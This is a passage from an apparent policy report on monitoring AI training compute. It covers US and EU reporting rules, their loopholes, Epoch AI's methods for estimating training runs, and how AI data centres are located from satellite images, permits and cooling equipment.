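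The order also did not say whether to use a chip's dense speed or its advertised speed, which is twice as high because it relies on skipping zeros (*sparsity*). How many H100s made a large cluster therefore depended on how the owner read the rule.

| Type of operation | Speed of one H100 (operations per second) | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.958 × 10^15 | 25,300 |
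| 8-bit, dense | 1.979 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1.979 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| 16-bit, dense | 0.99 × 10^15 | 101,000 |

*The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the US law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is the figure with sparsity. A client with 60,000 H100s who relied on it would have concluded that the cluster was reportable, but the dense 16-bit figure would have put the cluster below the reporting threshold.

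Smaller clusters could also exceed the model threshold if they ran for longer. The data centre with 10,000 H100e that would pass 10^26 operations on about day 146 has only a fifth of the capacity at the reporting threshold for clusters. The developer would have had to report the model even though nobody had to report the cluster.

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one. A hundred H100s could reach it in about 15 days, which many companies and some universities could afford. Cluster reports would not have helped find such a run.

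### Foreign customers of American clouds

The order also included a separate plan for foreign developers who rent American computers. The plan relied on emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks, and Biden informed Congress of the new requirements in a message contained in *House Document 118-75*.

The order directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking. Each report would give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Providers could let foreign resellers offer their services only if the resellers supplied the same information.

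For example, if a Chinese developer rented American chips through a Malaysian reseller, the reseller would report the rental to the American provider, which would report it to the Commerce Department. Resellers would also have to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses and sources of payment, and of the internet address and time of each connection.

A report of this kind has an advantage over one a developer would file about itself, because it comes from another company, the cloud provider. The provider has its own billing records and can see how many chips the customer used and for how long. It has a commercial interest in keeping the customer, but it would have to break the law on the customer's behalf to hide a training run. A treaty body could compare the provider's report with the developer's.

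The provider also has incomplete information, because it may not know how efficiently the customer used the chips. A customer that rented 50,500 H100s for 20 days would have needed to achieve 58 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed to pass 10^26 operations. That is higher than the 40 per cent assumed above but not obviously impossible, so the provider would have had to guess or ask the customer.

Under the temporary criteria, a foreign customer's training run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold in a single data centre. A customer that rented a cluster half that size could have trained the same model in 58 days without triggering a report. The plan also could not cover a foreign developer that owned its chips or rented them from a provider with no American connection.

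The Commerce Department proposed regulations to carry out the plan in January 2024, but had not made them final when Trump revoked the order.

### From one survey to quarterly reports

The department did collect some information from American developers. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use models. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), the reporting was to cover computing power, ownership of training data and details of safety tests.

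The survey could provide only a snapshot, and only of companies the bureau already knew about. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would have made reporting routine and made companies responsible for coming forward.

Each company would have emailed the bureau by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October to say whether it had carried out a large training run or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions on the order's topics (training, weights and red-team results) and on anything else related to the model's safety or to national security. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

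After its first report, a company with no further large runs or clusters would still have had to confirm this every quarter for seven consecutive quarters.

The forward-looking part of the rule mattered because training can be quick. If a company decided in March to start a 29-day run on 20 April, it would have had to tell the bureau by 15 April, before the run began. If it decided on 16 April, it could have waited until 15 July, 57 days after the run ended, and the bureau might not have received detailed answers until mid-August.

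The proposed rule also changed the definition of a large cluster. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded machines with slower connections, but dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. This second change would have made it harder to avoid reporting by splitting a cluster in two. Suppose a company had two buildings with 30,000 H100s each, joined by a 400-gigabit-per-second link. Using dense 8-bit speeds, neither building would have reached the order's threshold, but the two together would have exceeded the proposed one if the link counted as "data center networking".

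The rule would also have removed some of the ambiguity about speed, because it specified operations "without sparsity" and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. But it did not specify a precision, so the threshold could mean either 50,500 or 101,000 H100s.

Another change of wording might have created a loophole. The order applied to any *model* trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the proposed rule would have applied to any *training run* above that number. Developers often train a model in stages, for example by having it predict text first and then rewarding good answers. If the first stage took 8 × 10^25 operations and the second took 4 × 10^25, the model would have exceeded the threshold, but the developer could have argued that neither run did.

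### How much the government would have learned

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024. The number could be zero because, as the bureau acknowledged, the model threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". The bureau cited an estimate from the research group Epoch AI as evidence, even though it had already surveyed the companies. It expected the reports to take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15 of them.

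The survey answers were confidential. The reporting duties were based on the Defense Production Act, which prohibits the government from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Other governments would not have received the answers by default. The proposed rule suggests that some companies had given complete answers by September 2024, but does not give the number.

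Companies would also have reported on themselves, although the Act allows the president to inspect a company's records and premises and to take sworn testimony when this is necessary to enforce or administer the Act. The proposed rule quoted these powers as part of its legal basis, but its procedure consisted of emails, questions and written answers. Verifying the reports would have required inspectors who could compare a company's answers with its logs and hardware.

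### Did the law allow it?

Critics mainly objected to the order's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, pointed out that the order responded to much broader concerns, including discrimination and job losses. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called the order an overreach and urged Congress to reconsider the Act. Morrison Foerster questioned whether the Act authorised the government to compel these disclosures.

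The bureau answered that the armed forces increasingly depend on AI. Manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers, for example, use it to make their equipment more manoeuvrable. The government therefore needed to know which companies could supply advanced models, whether the models were reliable, and whether foreign agents could steal or manipulate them. The Act expressly allows the government to gather information for studies of defence industries.

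That makes the case for the reports stronger than the critics suggest, at least for information about security and reliability. The legal publication Lawfare also distinguishes the Act's information-gathering powers, which Biden used, from its core powers to compel companies to act. Asking a company what it is training is much less intrusive than telling it what to produce. The argument is weaker for a permanent reporting system covering every large model, including those with no military customer.

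Spies could also have targeted the information, because the answers from every leading American developer would together have shown where the most valuable weights were and how each company guarded them. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. A treaty body that held such records from several countries would face the same problem on a larger scale.

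### What happened to the rule

Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in an order that rescinded many of Biden's policies (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The proposed rule had not yet taken effect. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reported that the revocation halted the rulemaking and the requirement to submit safety test results.

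It is less clear whether the Commerce Department ever formally withdrew the proposed rule. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Reform Report*, which lists deregulatory actions that federal agencies completed in fiscal year 2025, does not include it. That omission is weak evidence, because the department could have abandoned the proposal without recording it as a deregulatory action. The quarterly reports never began, and the 2024 survey is the only known collection under the order's reporting duties for developers.

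A future president could in principle order new reports under the same authority, but only while the Defense Production Act remains in force. Congress has extended it many times, and the last extension Lawfare mentions ran until September 2026. Reports that depend on one president's order and a temporary law are a weak basis for international monitoring, because other countries could not count on the data continuing.

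### The European notification

The EU's duty to notify is part of an ordinary law, the AI Act, so a single official cannot revoke it. The duty starts at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The cluster of 50,500 H100s would reach that level in just under three days, and the data centre with 10,000 H100e in about 15 days.

The Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses systemic risk. The count is cumulative across the stages of training before release, so a developer that split the work into several runs would still have to add them up.

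Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers have to plan large runs and allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. If a company decided on 16 April to start the 29-day run on 20 April, its notice would be due by 30 April, with more than half of the run remaining. Under the proposed American rule, the same company could have waited until July to report.

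The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The provider can also argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Act does not require the notice to cover the location of the cluster or the security of the weights, both of which the American government asked about. Providers must separately keep technical documentation that covers the number of operations and the training time, which the Commission's AI Office can request.

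The Commission can designate a model without waiting for a company to come forward, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An outside estimate of training compute could prompt it to look into a model that nobody had notified.

The duty applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. An American or Chinese developer that wants European customers therefore has to comply, so the EU can obtain information about training runs outside its territory. But the Act does not cover models that a Chinese company offers only in China, or systems used exclusively for military purposes. Whether a developer has to report a model that it intends to keep for its own use is debatable. A government that wanted to break a treaty would probably use one of these gaps.

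The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act does not require the Commission to publish the companies' notices or their training compute figures. It is unclear how many notices the Commission has received, or whether any model has appeared on a public list.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through direct access, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to begin verifying a notification, because it can ask for the records behind a company's figure. The powers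 don't provide continuous monitoring, since the Commission would still depend on the company's records unless it had another source.

### What the United States has now

No federal rule has replaced the American compute reports. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine certain advanced models for 30 days before they give other trusted partners access. The order gave federal agencies until 1 August to decide which models it covers, based on classified tests of the models' hacking abilities rather than the amount of training compute.

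Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline but would not say whether they would publish it. The Congressional Research Service warns that the reviews could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review period is too short. A developer could also finish a very large training run without telling anyone, because the review concerns access to a completed model.

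A federal reporting duty could still return in another form. In a December 2025 order, Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to start work on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But the order also calls for minimal regulatory burden and sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws (Digital Policy Alert, *President adopted Presidential Executive Order on a National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework*). The standard might therefore replace state requirements without adding any compute reporting requirements.

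The most prominent recent commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page document, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord isn't legally enforceable, though its text allows for its measures to become law later.

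The accord calls for each company to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. CNA reports that on 3 December the White House and the companies agreed on some dates.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
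| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models and stop them entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Anyone can check whether a company has announced a process or named an auditor, but this is little evidence of the audit's quality. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits. The findings go to each company's board, and the published terms do not require the board to pass them to the government.

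The accord also omits some companies that the revoked order would have required to report their computing clusters. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Both companies run very large data centres. The signatories have not promised to report their chips or training runs. An auditor with access to a developer's internal records would be well placed to confirm the size of a training run, but the developer would have to agree to the check and to sharing the result outside the company.

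## Independent estimates of training compute

The American compute reports were confidential and have stopped, and the EU isn't required to publish the notices it receives. Other governments and everyone outside government therefore have to estimate the size of training runs from whatever developers disclose. The research group Epoch AI maintains the best-known collection of these estimates, in a public database of AI models going back to 1950.

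### What is in the database

Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a listed model must have a component that learns from data, its developer must have trained it, and there must be reliable documentation that it exists. A model that its developer kept secret would therefore not appear. Epoch AI also marks some models as notable, for example because they advanced the state of the art, cost over $1 million to train or have over a million monthly users.

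The database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026 and has since grown to 3,731. Only 1,429 of the 3,731 (38 per cent) have a training compute figure, according to Epoch AI's *Records*. New entries come from papers, press releases and news reports, which Epoch AI finds partly through a weekly automated web search. Major models should appear within two weeks of release, but less prominent ones can take months.

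Each entry also has a confidence label. Epoch AI's *Estimation* defines the labels as 90 per cent intervals, so a "Confident" estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP means the true figure probably lies between 10^25 and 9 × 10^25.

| Label | Likely error in either direction | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Up to 3 times | The developer reports the total, or nearly everything needed to calculate it |
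| Likely | Up to 10 times | An important detail is ambiguous, such as the precision of the arithmetic |
| Speculative | Up to about 31 times | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

### Where the six comes from

Epoch AI's preferred method counts the operations that training must have required, given the size of the model and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

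Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are short pieces of text. If training uses the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

The six is the number of operations per parameter per token. Two come from the forward pass, when the model processes a token and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from the backward pass, when the software has compared the model's prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the layers to find out how to reduce the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations because, at each layer, the software calculates how the parameters affect the error and also how the layer's inputs affect it, which it needs for the layer before.

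Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula should count only that fraction. If a model had a trillion parameters but used 50 billion per token, an outsider who knew only the total would overestimate its training compute by a factor of 20.

The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and *utilisation*, as in the earlier example of a data centre with 10,000 H100e. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs. Developers seldom report it, and only 63 of the 3,731 entries record the preferred measure of it, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

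### One model, two answers

Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, is one of the few large models with enough published detail to use both methods. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, reading each once. Counting operations gives:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Meta also reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, equivalent to 1,000 chips running for about 72 days. An A100 has a peak 16-bit speed of about 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. With an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, the hardware method gives:

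1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The second result is 8 per cent lower, but that agreement depends partly on the assumed utilisation of 40 per cent. At 30 per cent the result would be 5.8 × 10^23, and at 50 per cent 9.7 × 10^23. The comparison shows that Meta's figures are consistent with one another and with a normal level of utilisation.

Agreement between the two methods does not show that the underlying figures are true, because Meta supplied all of them. A company that wanted to hide half of a training run could halve both the tokens and the chip-hours it reported, and the two methods would still agree. Outsiders do the arithmetic independently, but most of their evidence comes from the developers.

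### When the developer discloses little

Epoch AI has also searched for every publicly disclosed model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models. Epoch rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision. None of those nine models comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and three come from Chinese companies. Eight models on the list have no compute figure.

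| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and amount of data |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Second-hand reports of hardware and training time |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 × 10^25 | Company comments about cost |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, available hardware and company statements |
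| o3 (OpenAI) | None, but probably above 10^25 | Performance and OpenAI's computing resources |

The evidence for GPT-4's training compute is so indirect that Epoch AI's documentation uses it as an example of a "speculative" estimate. Taken literally, that label means the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes both Llama 2 70B and Grok 3. The same estimate has a less pessimistic label, "low-precision", in the list of large models.

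If a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate the training compute of the developer's model from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the score of the developer's model, and takes the median across benchmarks.

To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data and estimated their compute as if it were undisclosed. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with a true figure of 3.8 × 10^25, and 4.6 times the true figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2.

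The method has become less useful as models have changed. Newer models perform better with the same training compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates how much the newer ones used. Epoch AI therefore declined to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch also excludes reasoning models such as o3, which score higher partly because they do more computation while answering.

Two estimates of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 differ widely. The list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently estimated from the model's test scores. But in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million spent on training xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If compute is roughly proportional to cost, GPT-4.5 used several times the listed amount and would have exceeded a cap of 10^26 FLOP.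 The lower figure may be due to weak test results. An Epoch AI analyst said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

### The gap in 2026

In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI does not appear to have published an estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026. The ten most recent entries in its *Data Insights*, from 16 September to 18 November, cover subjects such as chip shipments and the use of AI in mathematics papers, but none includes an estimate of a new model's training compute.

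OpenAI disclosed some details about the training of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the training run was the company's largest and used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they were Grace Blackwell chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) has the right unit in its headline but refers to 100,000 "server racks" in the text. Each of these racks holds 72 chips, so an estimate based on the text would be 72 times too high.

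The chip count is not enough without the running time, utilisation and precision. A Grace Blackwell chip can perform roughly 2.5 × 10^15 dense operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and twice as many in 8-bit. Suppose the run took between 30 and 120 days:

- 30 days, 16-bit, 30 per cent utilisation: about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP
- 120 days, 8-bit, 50 per cent utilisation: about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP

The higher figure is 13 times the lower one, and Grok 4 falls between them, so OpenAI's disclosure does not settle whether Astra set a new record. Others have guessed at the size of 2026 models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, suggests 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that is "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5.

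Missing estimates also make it harder to count large models. Grok 3 was the first model in the database above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If the database lists far fewer by then, the reason could be slower growth or more secrecy.

### A different number

In November 2026 OpenAI published another measure of its training progress, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says developers usually guard as a trade secret. The measure is log-perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before:

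log-perplexity = −(average logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token)

Lower scores on this measure are better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that solved open problems in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits expressed partly in this measure.

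The post gives no compute totals, and nobody can calculate them from log-perplexity alone, because better training methods can lower it without extra compute. A researcher at the testing organisation METR, speaking personally, thought this made perplexity a better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent progress comes from efficiency, as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But perplexity misses gains from reasoning. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although almost three years separate them.

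OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test without its help. Microsoft repeated it with permission and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. An inspector could do the same if developers gave access to their models before later training changed them.

### Which operations belong in the total?

Even a developer that disclosed everything would have to decide what to include in the total. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI, developers of most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text, as for all later training. Then new methods of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, made later training much more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training.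 A model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training might now need only $20 million and $2 million.

Reinforcement learning does not fit the usual formula well. Generating an attempt takes two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes another six. If a model generates four attempts of equal length and the developer uses only one for learning, the total is 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per parameter for each token it learns from. An estimate that counted only the six operations for learning would miss more than half of the computation.

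When a model is trained on *synthetic data*, text generated by another model, its training compute could be counted with or without the compute used to train that other model. If a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train generates the training data for one that takes 5 × 10^25, the second model's total could be 5 × 10^25 or 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^26, only the smaller total would comply. Distillation raises the same question, and the developer may not know how much compute the more advanced model took to train if a competitor owns it.

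Epoch AI counts only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at tasks such as coding. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably used more, since OpenAI's estimated spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it replies. A limit on training compute would not cover this, even if inspectors could measure training compute precisely.

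### Is a rough ranking good enough?

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* argues that compute figures matter because models with more training compute perform better. Despite all these difficulties, inexact estimates can still show which developers are ahead when the gaps are large. The estimate for Grok 3 is 22 times the one for GPT-4. If the Grok 3 estimate were three times too high and the GPT-4 estimate three times too low, Grok 3 would still have used more than twice as much compute. A threefold error would hardly affect long-term trends, because the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate they would grow nearly ten-million-fold in a decade.

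Rival models of the same generation are much harder to rank. The list gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference far smaller than the likely error. Both figures are also estimated from test scores, so ranking the models by compute mostly repeats the test results. Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude such estimates when they study how compute affects performance.

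A treaty cap would pose the same problem, because developers would have reason to train models just below it. Besides the 33 models on its list, Epoch AI found 22 that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot confidently rule out that they are above it. Rough estimates could help an inspectorate decide which models to ask about, but it would need better evidence to determine whether a model exceeded the cap.

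Epoch AI has also begun to estimate computing capacity by company. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents figures for research, training and answering users, and *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the five developers covered: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. A monitoring body could use these figures to rank developers even when the developers disclose nothing about individual models. The figures are much less useful for finding a particular run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site at the time could complete over 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month, so one run would have used less than 5 per cent of its monthly capacity.

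## Data-centre datasets built from satellite images, permits and energy reports

Even if a developer keeps the size of a training run secret, the building where it takes place is hard to hide, because a large AI data centre covers as much ground as dozens of football fields and needs heavy outdoor equipment to get rid of its heat. Epoch AI maintains a public database of these sites, mainly from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Anyone may download and reuse the data for free, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025). The European Union instead requires data centres to report their energy use.

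### Finding a site

The search usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post, which may give only a rough location. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through satellite images of the county and found new buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, the researchers also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

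From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Three features in combination give it away:

- *Cooling units* are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- *Backup generators*, usually diesel, stand in a row alongside the building.
- A *substation* connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In China it is often inside a building, with only the cables visible.

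Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are frequent but coarse. They show when a company clears land and adds roofs, but not individual cooling fans. To count the fans, analysts buy commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

Permits can provide details that satellite images lack. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. Their combined power often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly install much less. Applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. But a permit records only what a company intended to build, so analysts still need images to see what it has built.

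### From fans to megawatts

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power they can draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model estimates how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then give the site's power:

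IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

*IT power* is the power that the computers draw. The *cooling overhead* allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak *PUE* (power usage effectiveness) is the power capacity of the whole facility divided by that of its computers. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for everyone else.

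A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how the model works. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the site states the capacity in a different form, as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling:

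144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 per cent, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The convention effectively assumes that the water cools by about 5.6°C in the tower, and the same flow would remove a different amount of heat if the temperature drop were different. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be as much as double or half the modelled figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI also tuned the model to the cases for which it had reference figures, so a correct prediction for a new site would be stronger evidence.

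### From megawatts to chips

Converting the Omaha building's cooling capacity into IT power requires a value for the cooling overhead. Epoch AI says only that cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so for a Google site with a peak PUE of 1.2, the overhead must be between 1 and 1.2. A middle value of 1.1 gives an IT power of about 191 MW, while an overhead of 1 gives 211 MW and 1.2 gives 175 MW.

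Another formula converts IT power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The *server overhead* covers the other parts of an AI server, such as memory and ordinary processors. The *IT overhead*, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the rest of the computing equipment in the building.

An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. The server overhead factor is therefore 1,275 / 700 ≈ 1.82, and each chip accounts for 700 × 1.82 × 1.14 ≈ 1,450 watts of IT power. If the building contained only H100s, 191 MW would be enough for about 132,000 of them.

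Google mainly uses its own chips, however. When analysts don't know what a building contains, they infer the type of chip from estimates of which chips the owner has bought. Suppose the Omaha building held newer chips that draw 1,000 watts each and perform 4 × 10^15 dense 8-bit operations per second. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined overhead of 1.74, so the building could power about 110,000 of them. Their capacity in H100-equivalents would be:

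110,000 × (4 × 10^15) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 222,000 H100e

The same building would then have almost 70 per cent more computing capacity than if it held H100s. Even with a perfect measurement of the cooling, an inspector would still need to know which chips were inside to estimate that capacity.

### The Wisconsin error

Analysts also have to identify the type of cooling equipment correctly. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it got a cooling capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, about seven times that of the Omaha building and unrealistic for a building of Fairwater's size. The researchers later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. A cooling tower evaporates water, which carries away much more heat than dry air does, so the model had greatly overestimated each unit's capacity.

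The researchers noticed this error because the result was absurd. They might have missed a 50 per cent error if no other source had contradicted it, so they look for several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates of the power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. The evidence included the substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines on the site.

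### Accuracy and coverage

According to Epoch AI's own analysis, 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so for an estimate of 100 MW the true figure should usually be between 71 and 140 MW. These estimates are much more accurate than its estimates of training compute, where even the "Confident" label allows for a threefold error in either direction. The factor of 1.4 applies only to power, and estimates in H100e can also be wrong about the chips.

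The figures describe what a site could do at full power. Epoch AI notes in an overview of 99 sites that data centres typically use only 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of that capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December 2026 was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

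This percentage is the closest thing to a detection rate from any of the AI sources discussed so far. Nobody has a full list of AI data centres, so Epoch AI compares the capacity in its database with an estimate of the world's total based on chip sales. The wide interval shows how uncertain the comparison is. If the true figure is 30 per cent, the database misses 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Some of that capacity is missing because Epoch AI chose to concentrate on large sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024.

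### What escapes the method

Data centres that use less than 100 MW are harder to find, because they attract less news coverage and take up less land. They are still large enough to matter for a treaty. A site with 100 MW of IT power could run about 69,000 H100s, which at 40 per cent of peak speed would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 21 days. The cluster of 50,500 H100s that American companies would have had to report under Biden's order needs only about 73 MW. A developer that wanted to avoid attention could also divide its chips among several smaller sites.

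The computing capacity of some large data centres is hard to estimate even after someone has found them. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, the company's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building, but a government determined to hide its computing capacity might accept the extra cost.

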